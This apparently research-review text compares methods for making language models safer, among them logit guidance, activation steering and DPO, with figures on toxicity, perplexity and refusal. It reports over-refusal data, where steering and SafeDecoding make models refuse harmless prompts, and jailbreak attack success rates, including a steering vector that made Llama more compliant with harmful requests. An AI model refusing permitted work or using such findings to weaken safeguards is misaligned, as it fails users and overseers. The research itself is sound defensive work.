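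Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters. They lowered α from 2 to 1.5 to make the text more natural and added a penalty against repetition, but they did not measure perplexity. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero. On ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful insinuations and stereotypes without slurs, 1.5% of the guided continuations were toxic. Surana and colleagues attribute this to the anti-expert's training on openly abusive comments, and suggest training one on implicit hate. They had no unguided result on ToxiGen, so the 1.5% doesn't establish that guidance works less well there. The figure may also be too low, since Perspective tends to miss implicit hate.

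### Why the expert matters

In the anti-expert-only version, the base model takes the expert's place, and the rule becomes

new logits = (1 + α)z_B − αz_A

Using the base model as the expert avoids training one, but it roughly doubled GPT-2's perplexity and reduced the variety of its text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a poorer contrast. The base model and the anti-expert differ in toxicity, but also in everything else that distinguishes general web text from online comments.

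The anti-expert-only rule can harm ordinary sentences. Suppose the base model scores a common word 1 logit above an odd one, and the anti-expert, trained on informal comments, scores it 2 logits above. At α = 2 the new difference is 3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1, so the odd word becomes the likelier one. An expert trained on polite comments from the same source would also score the common word about 2 logits higher, which would cancel the anti-expert's effect and leave the base model's difference of 1. Where the anti-expert scores both words equally, the anti-expert-only rule triples the base model's difference. With only two candidate words, this raises a 60% probability to 77%, which helps to explain the loss of variety.

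The helper models do not have to be fine-tuned. In *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Trache (2026) obtained all three sets of logits from Llama 3.1 8B by giving it different instructions. The expert copy was told to be careful and respectful, and the anti-expert copy was given a description of an assistant that insults people and provokes conflict. The program uses only the anti-expert's scores and never shows its text. Trache tested this on 240 PRISM prompts per run, measuring the distance in toxicity between the output and the answer the user had accepted, much as Florea did.

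| Rule | Toxicity distance at α = 0.25 | Toxicity distance at α = 2.2 | MMLU at α = 2.2 | Perplexity at α = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | – | – | 70.6% | 3.23 |
| Anti-expert only | 15.3% worse | 9.6% better | 68.5% | 3.32 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 8.7% worse | 12.65% better | 70.2% | 2.96 |

The version with an expert did better on all three measures at high strength. The anti-expert-only rule lost 2 points on MMLU, which is near the smallest difference detectable with 1,000 questions, but the loss grew as α increased, so chance is a less likely explanation.

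Weak guidance gave puzzling results. At α = 0.25, where the answers should still resemble the unguided model's, toxicity distance was clearly worse, and with the expert the perplexity had already dropped from 3.23 to about 2.72. Trache suggests that a weak signal cannot overcome the base model's usual preferences, but that would explain a lack of change, not a deterioration. Possible causes include noise, since the results varied a good deal between samples of prompts, and some difference in set-up between the guided and unguided runs. The thesis's abstract gives a perplexity change of less than 1%, but in the detailed results perplexity fell 8% from the unguided model. It rose by about 9% from the weakest to the strongest guidance, which is probably a better estimate of how strengthening the guidance affected perplexity.

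One of Trache's examples shows both the value of an expert and the weakness of comparing answers by toxicity scores. A user asked why fat people are so lazy. With only the anti-expert, the model noted the stereotype but then offered fatigue and inactivity as explanations, partly accepting the premise. With the expert added, it replied that everyone is different. This reply's toxicity scores were very close to those of the accepted answer, although it contained none of that answer's information about genetics, diet and medication.

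### Scoring each candidate with a reward model

Instead of contrasting two language models, a program can score each candidate token with a reward model or classifier:

new logit of token v = z_B(v) + α · r(text so far, followed by v)

Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), a 2023 method, adjusts the scores of the most likely next tokens this way. Another Delft thesis, *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), applied the idea to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each step, the toxicity classifier Detoxify scored the 20 most likely tokens on six kinds of toxicity. The program weighted each token's scores by how much the user seemed to dislike each kind, added them up, multiplied the total by a factor α and subtracted the result from the token's log-probability.

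Coroi set α to 30,000, but the resulting correction can be small. With a weight of 0.03 and a toxicity score of 0.0005, both plausible for ordinary text, it is 0.45. Values of α can therefore be compared between methods only if the scores they multiply have the same scale.

Over three samples of 200 PRISM prompts, the average toxicity distance fell by 21%, while perplexity rose from 2.05 to 2.24 and MMLU accuracy fell from 66.1% to 65.7%. The benefit is small in absolute terms, because the distance started at only about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. MMLU is also an easy test for this method, because the model answers each question with a single letter, and a toxicity classifier is unlikely to score one letter very differently from another.

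Neither test would detect a change in an answer's content. When a user asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unguided model mentioned a history of conquests and wars. The guided model left that out and described teachings of compassion and tolerance. Its answer was fluent and suited a user who disliked attacks on identity, but it gave a different account of the subject.

A reward model can also score an unfinished sentence incorrectly, as in the question about killing a Python process. Suppose the next token has an 80% probability of being "kill" and a 20% probability of being "stop". A classifier that reacts to alarming words might give "To kill" a 40% chance of being acceptable and "To stop" a 100% chance. If the correction adds α times the logarithm of that chance to each token's score, and α is 2, it multiplies the weight of "kill" by 0.4², or 0.16. After rescaling, the probability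 of "kill" falls from 80% to 39%.

The remedy is to train the classifier to predict whether the finished text will be acceptable. FUDGE, a method from 2021, does this by training its classifier on unfinished texts, each labeled according to its finished version. If 99% of answers that begin "To kill" in this context turn out to be harmless, a well-calibrated classifier gives a score of 0.99, and the probability of "kill" stays very close to its original 80%. If the predictions are perfectly calibrated for the base model's own continuations and α = 1, Bayes' rule implies that the guided model samples from the base model's distribution over acceptable texts, which is the ideal described earlier. Calibration on toxic comments alone would not be enough, because the classifier also has to be right about harmless answers that contain alarming words.

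### Reading the model's own states

Two other methods need no separate reward model. The first, SASA, builds on the finding that a language model's internal states already separate toxic from harmless text. In *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiris*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran about 2 million labelled comments through each model and computed the flat boundary that best divides the two groups of states. During generation, SASA checks where each candidate token would put the text relative to this boundary. The further the text would be on the harmless side, the more SASA raises the token's logit. After a hostile prompt ending in "I wish you", SASA lowered the probability of "die" from 3% to 0.3%. Unlike activation steering, SASA leaves the internal states unchanged and adjusts only the logits.

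Ko and colleagues compared SASA with RAD on Llama-2-7b. The provocative prompts in the table consistently lead ordinary models to produce toxic text. Each entry gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25, followed by the perplexity of the continuations under Llama-2-70b.

| Method and strength | Harmless prompts | Provocative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 19.0% / 5.14 | 97.4% / 5.28 |
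| RAD, 50 | 8.6% / 5.46 | 87.0% / 5.59 |
| RAD, 500 | 2.7% / 6.41 | 49.9% / 7.33 |
| SASA, 50 | 5.4% / 7.01 | 68.6% / 6.75 |
| SASA, 500 | 2.1% / 7.59 | 44.7% / 7.20 |

On provocative prompts, SASA at full strength was both safer and slightly more fluent than RAD. On harmless prompts, which matter more for judging the effect on ordinary users, RAD did better on both measures. At a strength of 500, it left 2.7% of prompts with a toxic continuation at a perplexity of 6.41, while SASA at a strength of 100 left 3.5% at 7.34. Three quarters of SASA's total perplexity increase on harmless prompts had occurred by a strength of 50, so weak guidance can still reduce fluency considerably. A separate table for GPT-2 Large lists much higher perplexities for older methods, including DExperts, but those figures come from earlier work in which even the unguided model scored 25.5 instead of 6.6, so they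 can't support a comparison.

The other method compares the model's layers with one another. The last step of the network, which turns internal states into logits, also works on the states of earlier layers, so each layer can supply its own next-token probabilities. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, look for three layers. The toxic layer T is the one where the states for safe and unsafe text differ most. The safety layer S gives the predictions that differ most from T's, and the "hallucination" layer H gives those that differ most from the final output's. DSCD combines them into a makeshift anti-expert,

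q_bad = q_H − q_S + q_T

and subtracts the logarithm of q_bad from that of the final layer's probabilities. To protect fluency, it considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

Dong and colleagues tested this on attack prompts from the SafeEdit dataset. They measured fluency with a score based on short sequences of words, where higher is better, and did not report perplexity.

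| Model | Safe answers (unguided / DSCD) | Fluency (unguided / DSCD) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 57.5% / 65.9% | 7.33 / 6.87 |
| Llama-2-7b, uncensored version | 36.0% / 50.9% | 6.85 / 6.37 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 42.1% / 57.9% | 7.82 / 7.49 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 43.3% / 51.3% | 7.22 / 6.03 |

All four models became safer and less fluent by these measures, although Dong and colleagues emphasise the method's fluency. The safety gains may be overstated. Dong and colleagues say that RoBERTa, the small classifier that judged the answers, reacts to particular words without understanding the text. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, Llama-2-7b-chat's gain shrank from 8 points to 3 and Qwen2's from 16 to 5. On ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, the method raised the three tested models' win rates against an older OpenAI model by 1 to 2.5 points. The increase may be noise, but there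 is no sign of a loss.

### How strongly, and on which tokens?

The most drastic form of guidance bans words. When Ko and colleagues added a list of 403 forbidden words to SASA, the average toxicity score of the most toxic continuation fell from 0.43 to 0.18 on provocative prompts, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. A ban acts like an infinitely strong correction that ignores context, so the model has to finish the sentence with the remaining words.

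Averages can hide the damage from high strength. In Coroi's experiments, average perplexity stayed low at values of α above 45,000, but some individual answers had a perplexity above 110. A sensible way to choose α is therefore to raise it gradually on a separate set of prompts, watch the worst answers as well as the average, and stop when further fluency losses bring little extra safety. Liu and colleagues took a similar approach when using DExperts to control sentiment, stopping at a strength of 3.2, where the trade-off began to worsen.

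Applying guidance to every token adds risk without adding safety wherever the text is already harmless. One of Coroi's variants acts only when a candidate's toxicity score T exceeds a threshold τ, the median score of the answers that the user has accepted. For each kind of toxicity the penalty is proportional to

[max(0, log T − log τ)]²

If τ is 0.01, a candidate with a score of 0.005 gets no penalty. A score of 0.02 gives a penalty of 0.48, and a score of 0.1 gives 5.3, before the program multiplies the penalty by α and the user's weight. This variant changed about 13% of answers, compared with 78% for constant guidance, and raised perplexity by 0.1, compared with 0.19. It also reduced the average toxicity distance less, by 15% compared with 21%. On the 78 prompts where it acted, it reduced the distance by 34%.

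SafeDecoding, a 2024 method for defending chat models against attacks, guides only the first few tokens, which largely determine whether the model answers or refuses. This greatly limits how much small errors accumulate. In the earlier example, where guidance ruins one token in a thousand, guiding only the first three tokens would leave 99.7% of solutions intact instead of 82%.

However, over-refusal also begins in the opening. Dong and colleagues compared SafeDecoding with DSCD on Llama-2-7b-chat. SafeDecoding cut the PAIR attack's success rate from 18% to 4%, while DSCD cut it only to 10%. On harmless AlpacaEval instructions, their table lists 93.9% for the unguided model, 91.8% for DSCD and 77.6% for SafeDecoding. The column is labelled attack success rate, which for harmless instructions presumably means the share that the model answered. The percentages fit a sample of 49, of which the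 model answered 46 without guidance and 38 with SafeDecoding. If that reading is right, guiding only the first tokens preserved the wording of the answers but stopped the model from giving some of them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample is small, and a correction that left harmless prompts alone would avoid the problem.

### The extra computation

The methods differ most clearly in what they need and how much they slow the model down.

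| Method | What it needs | What it adds at each token | Measured effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Two fine-tuned helpers with the base model's vocabulary | Two model passes | 0.2 to 2.0 seconds per continuation |
| Anti-expert only | One such helper | One model pass | – |
| Contrasting prompts | One or two extra prompts | One or two passes of the base model | – |
| RAD | A reward model | A score for each candidate | 2.9 to 5.6 hours for a test run |
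| Coroi's method | A toxicity classifier | 20 classifier scores | 30.6 to 13–15 tokens per second |
| SASA | Labelled text and access to internal states | A check of each candidate's state | 2.9 to 3.1 hours for a test run |
| DSCD | Access to internal states | Predictions from earlier layers | From 14% faster to 16% slower |

The tenfold slowdown for DExperts comes from Surana and colleagues' replication and is probably not typical. Three models of equal size should take about three times as long as one, so much of the delay must come from how they ran the models. Their guided generation took 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen, where continuations could be 30 tokens long instead of 20. The extra length alone would raise the time from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds. Surana and colleagues attribute the longer time to the method doing more work on difficult prompts, but DExperts performs the same computation for every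 token.

Using small helper models greatly reduces the computation DExperts adds to a large base model, though perplexity was slightly higher in Liu and colleagues' test. Contrasting prompts can't reduce computation this way, because every extra pass uses the full model. Classifier guidance runs faster with fewer candidates. Coroi's program produced 21 to 29 tokens per second with 5 candidates and 7 to 10 with 50, while the reduction in toxicity distance stayed broadly similar. RAD could also run faster than Ko and colleagues measured, since they did not reuse its earlier computations from one token to the next.

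## What does steering the model's internal activations gain and cost?

Activation steering acts earlier than logit guidance, on the model's internal states. Weak steering can change a model's behaviour noticeably with little loss of fluency. But the losses grow faster than the steering strength, and multi-step arithmetic gets worse at much lower strengths than multiple-choice accuracy does. In the broadest comparison so far, on models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, any steering method that had a stronger effect than a written prompt also did more damage.

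### How to build and apply a steering vector

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied it to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, one of them refusal. To find a refusal vector, the program takes a few hundred requests and pairs each with a refusing answer and a complying one. It runs the model on both versions and records the internal state after a chosen layer, at the token that carries the answer. It then subtracts one state from the other and averages over all N requests:

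v = (1/N) · Σ_i (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

Here h⁺ is the state with the refusal and h⁻ the state with compliance. While the model writes its answer, the program replaces the state x at that layer with

x′ = x + αv

at every token. A positive α pushes towards refusal and a negative one away from it.

How well steering works depends on the layer. Raj tried every layer at strengths (α) of −1 and +1, then tested nine strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one. Steering worked best 35 to 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but 63 to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. The same α can also be a small change in one model and a large one in another, because their internal states differ in size. Raj therefore reports a relative strength, η, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the state.

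### Why benign prompts are affected

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety vector by comparing refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to benign ones. The two sets differ in subject matter as well as in whether the model refuses, so the vector contains both differences.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers, one for refusal and one for violent subject matter. If refusals of violent requests average (3, 2) and answers to benign requests average (1, 0), the steering vector is the difference, (2, 2). Adding it to the question about the Python process makes a refusal more likely, but also makes the model treat the question as more violent. If the vector were instead computed from refusals and answers to the same violent requests, the averages would be (3, 2) and (1, 2), and the vector would be (2, 0), which changes only refusal.

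Even the cleaner vector pushes every prompt towards refusal, whether or not the prompt is harmful. Sun, Yan and colleagues measured this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using harmful requests disguised by two automated attacks and the hard subset of OR-Bench:

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| 0.3 | 54.7% | 63.1% |
| 0.5 | 60.5% | 65.8% |
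| 0.7 | 65.7% | 68.7% |

Steering increased needless refusals by about one point for every two points it added to refusals of harmful requests. The hard subset exaggerates the overall level of needless refusals, but steering caused the increase.

Steering one behaviour can also change others. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours in turn and measured the other six. With η fixed at 0.2, the average side effect was largest about 42% of the way through the network, where it changed the probability of the measured answer by 3.6 percentage points. At the other depths it was 0.6 to 1.6 points. Three of the four models responded best to steering at around that depth, so the layers where steering works best may also be where its side effects are largest. The angle between two vectors only weakly predicted the direction of the side effect and did not predict its size.

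Adding a strong vector also weakens the information about the user's question, even if the vector itself is harmless, because the model rescales each state to a standard size before a layer uses it. If the added vector is perpendicular to the state and η times as long, the rescaling shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + η²) of its former size, which is 98% at η = 0.2, 89% at 0.5 and 71% at 1.

### Perplexity rises faster than strength

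Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, measured perplexity when steering Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than most in this field, to be less deceptive. Luikham computed directions from conversations in which the model was told to lie or to be honest, then subtracted them at every token in layers 19 to 32 of 80. One version used activations from the last token of the prompt, and another averaged them over the response. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 for directions associated with fabrication (making false statements). The unsteered model scored 4.81.

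| Direction | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.9 | 5.1–5.2 | 5.7–5.9 |
| From the prompt | 5.2 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| From the response | 8.0 | 48.2 | 276 |

Steering along the prompt direction increases the logarithm of perplexity about five times as much at strength 1 as at 0.5, and almost thirteen times as much at 1.5. This is faster than growth with the square of the strength, which would give four and nine times. Random directions follow nearly the same curve, but the increase at each strength is only about a sixth as large, so the length of the learned direction does not fully explain its effect on perplexity. The learned direction is probably among those to which the model's predictions are most sensitive, which would also explain why it changes behaviour and a random one mostly does not.

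Most of the benefit, by contrast, comes at low strength. Luikham also steered against omission, in which the model conceals a relevant fact, and had GPT-4.1 Mini score the answers from 0 to 100, with lower scores better. In scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but did not instruct it to, the average score fell from 49.7 without steering to 25.6 at strength 0.5, 17.4 at strength 1 and 14.2 at strength 1.5. Perplexity rose from 4.81 to 5.25, 7.32 and 13.44 at the same strengths. Strength 0.5 thus brought two thirds of the total improvement with a 9% rise in perplexity, while going from 1 to 1.5 lowered the score by three more points and nearly doubled perplexity.

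Directions taken from the response did worse on both counts. At strength 1.5, the omission direction raised the omission score to 61, above its starting value. This may be because averaging over the response captures the wording of the answers as well as the decision to deceive.

These figures don't translate directly into worse answers. The judge rated the answers 97 out of 100 for coherence even at strength 1.5, with the prompt direction for omission. But the judge was more lenient than a human rater with damaged text, giving an average of 50 to answers that scored below 90 for coherence, compared with the human's 24.

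### Is there a safe range of strengths?

Raj looked for an acceptable steering strength by limiting the loss of accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. A strength was acceptable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within 1, 3 or 5 points on all three tests. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj picked the acceptable strength with the largest effect, then tested it on new questions without further adjustment.

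| Permitted loss | Combinations where any steering was acceptable | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

Steering passed only if it kept its effect on behaviour and preserved the model's accuracy. The effect rarely disappeared. Averaged over all the selected strengths, steering moved the probability of the target answer by 12.5 points in the selection data and 12.4 points in the new data. Most failures at the 1-point limit occurred because the model's accuracy was not preserved.

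Whether steering meets that limit also depends partly on sample size. If steering changes 4% of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change in accuracy still extends about 1 point below zero. Raj acknowledges that the low pass rate may reflect this uncertainty as well as real damage. With a limit of 3 points, pass rates are higher, ranging from 8 of 14 for Mistral to 12 of 14 for Qwen2.5.

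The first of the three tests to reach the limit was often HellaSwag in Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and usually MMLU in Llama 3.1. Abilities outside the protected tests declined more. At the strengths chosen for the 3-point limit, GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average and WikiText-2 perplexity rose by 6.6%. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations, but one would expect a larger loss on a test that requires complete solutions. Losses on both measures tended to be larger with stronger steering.

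Steering strengths that protect accuracy may be too weak to improve safety. Raj had the models write full answers to 24 prompts per behaviour at the 3-point strengths, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored them from 0 to 4. Steering away from refusal lowered the average refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal gave 2.51, slightly below the unsteered score. In the multiple-choice tests, the refusal vectors only had to shift the models' preference between two given answers. Steering away from refusal also made Llama 3.1 write without stopping on seven prompts, which a multiple-choice test could not detect.

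### Steering and prompting on the same tasks

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task was to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, whatever the question, so the results bear on safety only indirectly. The study measured eleven side effects, including changes in accuracy, fluency, social bias, the success of harmful requests and false refusals. The table shows some results for the smaller model on ordinary English instructions. A language model scored each quality from 0 to 2.

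| Method | Where it acts | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Input text | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of averages | One layer, fixed vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| SSV | One layer, trained fixed vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| S-PSR | One layer, strength varies by token | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| A-PSR | All layers, strength varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
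| LoReFT | Four layers, a few prompt tokens | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

A-PSR and LoReFT put the concept into more answers than the prompt did, but those answers strayed further from the question. Across both models and all strengths tested, any steering method that beat the prompt on concept score also had a larger average side effect. Yang, Jiang and colleagues checked whether this result depended on weighting the eleven side effects equally. The result held in over 99.8% of a million random weightings, and in about 90% when a few side effects dominated the weighting.

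Fluency is a poor warning sign of lost relevance here, since the relevance of A-PSR's answers fell by a quarter of the scale while their fluency hardly dropped. Accuracy isn't a reliable guide to over-refusal either, because the ranking of methods by false refusals was weakly or even negatively correlated with most of the other rankings.

The side effects were often worse in languages other than English. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the loss of fluency under the difference of averages rose from 0.26 to 0.58, while the loss under the prompt stayed below 0.02. A vector built from English examples may therefore have worse side effects for speakers of other languages, much as safety training does.

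### Why a prompt may disturb less

A system prompt also changes the model's internal activations. Subtracting the activations without the prompt from those with it gives a vector for each layer and token. Adding these vectors to the unprompted model's activations would reproduce the prompted model's answers. In this sense, prompting is equivalent to steering with a different vector for every layer, token and request, whereas ordinary steering uses the same vector throughout.

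Suppose a prompt shifts the model's internal state by 5 units at the first token of an answer, where the model decides whether to refuse, and by nothing at the next 99. A constant vector that matches this shift at the first token also shifts the other 99 by 5 units. Reducing the vector to the average shift of 0.05 units would barely affect those 99 tokens, but it would also have little effect on the decision to refuse.

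Yang, Jiang and colleagues suggest another reason. A prompt relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, and training has already taught the model to do that while answering the question. A vector computed from averages has not been checked against the answers it produces. Consistent with this explanation, methods that train the vector on such answers generally had better trade-offs than methods that only compute it.

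A prompt's effect also depends on its wording. A fixed one-sentence instruction to mention the concept lowered relevance by 0.30 points, almost three times as much as the tailored prompt did, and produced a smaller gain. Prompting doesn't automatically avoid over-refusal either, as Zheng and colleagues found with safety prompts.

### Steering only when a state crosses a boundary

The simplest remedy for steering benign prompts is to check the state first. A classifier with weights w and threshold b looks at each state, and the program applies

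x′ = x + αv if w · x > b, and x′ = x otherwise

When a classifier decides whether to steer, steering affects a benign prompt only if the classifier wrongly flags it. If steering lowers accuracy by 10 points and the classifier wrongly flags 4% of benign prompts, average accuracy on benign prompts falls by 0.4 points.

Luikham did not steer this way, but trained classifiers of the kind it would need. On the response tokens, they correctly classified 91% of spontaneously deceptive answers and 96% of honest ones. On the last token of the prompt, they were barely better than chance and would have flagged about 72% of the honest cases as deceptive. Yet the best steering directions came from that last token. A program may therefore need to take its steering vector from the end of the prompt but run its classifier on the response, where it can detect deception only after the model has started to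 answer.

The steering direction can also come from a boundary between desired and undesired states. ODESteer, one of the methods that Sun, Yan and colleagues tested, learns a curved boundary and moves the model's state in several small steps, recomputing the direction each time. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it produced fewer refusals of harmful requests than simpler steering did, with a similar loss of capability, so a more elaborate method does not guarantee a better trade-off.

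### Adjusting the strength by token or steering only a prefix

S-PSR and A-PSR learn to imitate the effect of a written prompt, using a gate that sets the steering strength at each token according to the current state. In the table, S-PSR had a slightly stronger effect than SSV, which adds a constant vector at the same layer, but it also lost slightly more fluency, as SSV might if its vector were somewhat stronger. Varying the strength by token was therefore not enough to reduce the loss of fluency. A-PSR applies the same idea at all layers, and its loss of fluency was less than a fifth as large despite a much stronger effect. Many small adjustments may disturb the text less than one large one, which would also fit the finding that the 1% edits to neurons reduced toxicity with less perplexity than DPO.

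Prefix steering limits the intervention to the start of the text. The model processes later tokens normally, but they still draw on the altered states through attention, so the effect can last. LoReFT is similar, changing the activations at only the first five and last five tokens of the prompt and none in the answer. Its loss of fluency was about a ninth of SSV's, though its loss of relevance was still large. LoReFT also acts at four layers and learns a more flexible change than a single vector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of leaving the answer alone. For safety, prefix steering has the same limitation as guiding only the first few tokens' scores. Needless refusals also begin at the start, so limiting the intervention to the start doesn't rule them out.

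### Changing only the relevant parts

Sun, Yan and colleagues use the steering vector to decide which parts of the network to change. Their method makes a small permanent edit to selected attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, and to selected neurons. For a part with weights W and input h, the output becomes

Wh + λ(k · h)v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one and k points along Wᵀv, the inputs to which this part already responds along the steering direction. If k · h is 2 for a threatening request and 0.1 for a sum, the request gets twenty times as large a push. The number λ is zero for parts that have little to do with the behaviour. Because the edit is permanent, it adds no computation during generation, but the operator can no longer adjust it for each user.

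The researchers tested whether the choice of k matters by replacing it with each part's average input, which made the edit less responsive to the particular request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusals of harmful requests stayed at 88%, but average accuracy on arithmetic, programming and commonsense questions fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. On Mistral-7B, the same change raised refusals from 73% to 77% and lowered accuracy from 40.2% to 34.0%. Matching the edit to the input therefore preserved about 6 points of accuracy in both models, but made Mistral somewhat less safe.

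The edited and steered versions of Llama-2 both wrongly refused about 66% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, but the edited one refused 28 percentage points more of the harmful requests. Its average accuracy was still 7.5 points below the original model's 35.5%.

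## What do studies that test several methods on the same models find?

Most results on DPO, system prompts, logit guidance and activation steering come from separate papers, so comparing their numbers does not rank the methods. Results vary widely even for DPO alone. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), the base version of Mistral-7B responded safely to only 45.2% of 500 harmful requests after DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of paired safe and unsafe answers. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained three chat models on a selection from the same data, and those models gave harmful answers to less than 7% of harmful requests, even under attack. The two studies used different starting models, selections of pairs, test requests and judges.

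The measured loss in performance varies too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' Mistral model lost 1.6 points on general tests. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), DPO made a Mistral model safer than training on step-by-step reasoning did, but the model's utility score was 41.5% instead of 48.3%. According to *QA-LIGN* (2025), a smaller batch size may make a DPO model safer but less helpful on innocuous prompts. Running several methods on the same models removes most of these differences, although researchers still have to choose a strength for each method.

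### DPO and steering with the same training data

Guan and colleagues compared DPO with three steering methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fitted all four methods on the same 5,406 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. DPO treated the safe answer as the preferred one. Contrastive activation addition worked much as in Raj's experiments, but with the vector scaled to length one. For probe steering, they trained a linear classifier to separate the states for safe answers from those for unsafe answers, then added the direction it had learned.

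Flow steering is more flexible. A small neural network f learns how to move unsafe states towards safe ones, and during generation the program repeats this step three times:

x ← x + (0.7/3) · f(x, t)

Here x is the internal state and t is how far it has moved along the path. The shift depends on the current state, whereas contrastive activation addition and probe steering add the same vector whatever the state.

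The researchers tested the models on about 313 harmful requests under two attacks, one that wraps the request in a role-play and one that pressures the model not to refuse. They measured over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent.

| Method | Role-play attack succeeds | Pressure attack succeeds | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
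|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 28.8 | 20.5 | 65.9 | 78.8 | 74.7 |
| DPO | 2.7 | 1.7 | 27.7 | 65.3 | 79.0 | 71.3 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.7 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 66.3 | 79.0 | 75.3 |
| Probe steering | 40.9 | 28.9 | 20.3 | 65.7 | 78.8 | 76.0 |
| Flow steering | 30.8 | 19.8 | 28.1 | 61.6 | 78.2 | 79.3 |

DPO stopped almost all of the attacks, raised over-refusal by 7 points and barely changed accuracy. Flow steering stopped only a quarter to a third of them, raised over-refusal about as much as DPO did and lowered MMLU scores by 4 points. The two fixed-vector methods changed almost nothing.

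The HumanEval scores are less informative than they look. Every model's score is a multiple of 2 points, which suggests a sample of 50 tasks. DPO's average loss of 3.4 points would then be five programs out of 150. Flow steering's gain comes from the 14-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 76% to 94%. Later training on ordinary instructions raised the same model's score to 92% without steering, so the original 76% probably understated its programming ability.

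Guan and colleagues did not measure perplexity or have anyone compare the quality of ordinary answers, so their results can't show whether DPO also made the models less fluent. It did in the neuron-level study, where it doubled the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B. Their safety figures are better supported, because the automatic judge agreed with a human reviewer on 98.6% of 624 answers. However, all of those answers came from unmodified models, and the check did not cover over-refusal.

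Guan and colleagues used the same training data for the methods but did not match their strength. They fixed the strength of all three steering methods in advance and chose only the layer by a small trial. A vector of length one is often short compared with a model's internal states, so the fixed-vector methods may have been too weak to have much effect. More strength would not necessarily have helped, though. In a later search on Llama, contrastive activation addition at the middle layer and four times the strength raised harmful answers from 38.8% to 61.8% and lowered over-refusal from 11.5% to 2%. The vector made the model more compliant with harmful and harmless requests alike, possibly because many of the safe answers in the data were harmless advice rather than refusals.

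Better tuning could improve flow steering, though probably not enough to overtake DPO. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the best setting in the search cut harmful answers from 32.0% to 17.2%, with over-refusal at 4%. Steering the same layer at the strength used in the main comparison cut harmful answers only to 26.3%. The search did not include capability tests, so the stronger setting's effect on capability is unknown.

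### Costs by model size

The averages conceal large differences between the models. Each cell gives the result without a method, with DPO and with flow steering, in percent.

| Model | Role-play attack succeeds | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.3 / 1.3 / 65.2 | 47.6 / 69.2 / 63.2 | 57.6 / 58.2 / 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6 / 0.0 / 15.3 | 10.8 / 8.8 / 14.8 | 65.2 / 62.4 / 65.6 |
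| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 / 6.7 / 11.8 | 3.2 / 5.2 / 6.4 | 75.0 / 75.2 / 76.0 |

DPO raised over-refusal by almost 22 points in the smallest model, lowered it by 2 in the 8-billion-parameter model and raised it by 2 in the 14-billion-parameter one, so the whole average increase comes from the smallest model. Flow steering's loss on MMLU also comes entirely from the smallest model, which lost 14 points while the other two gained slightly.

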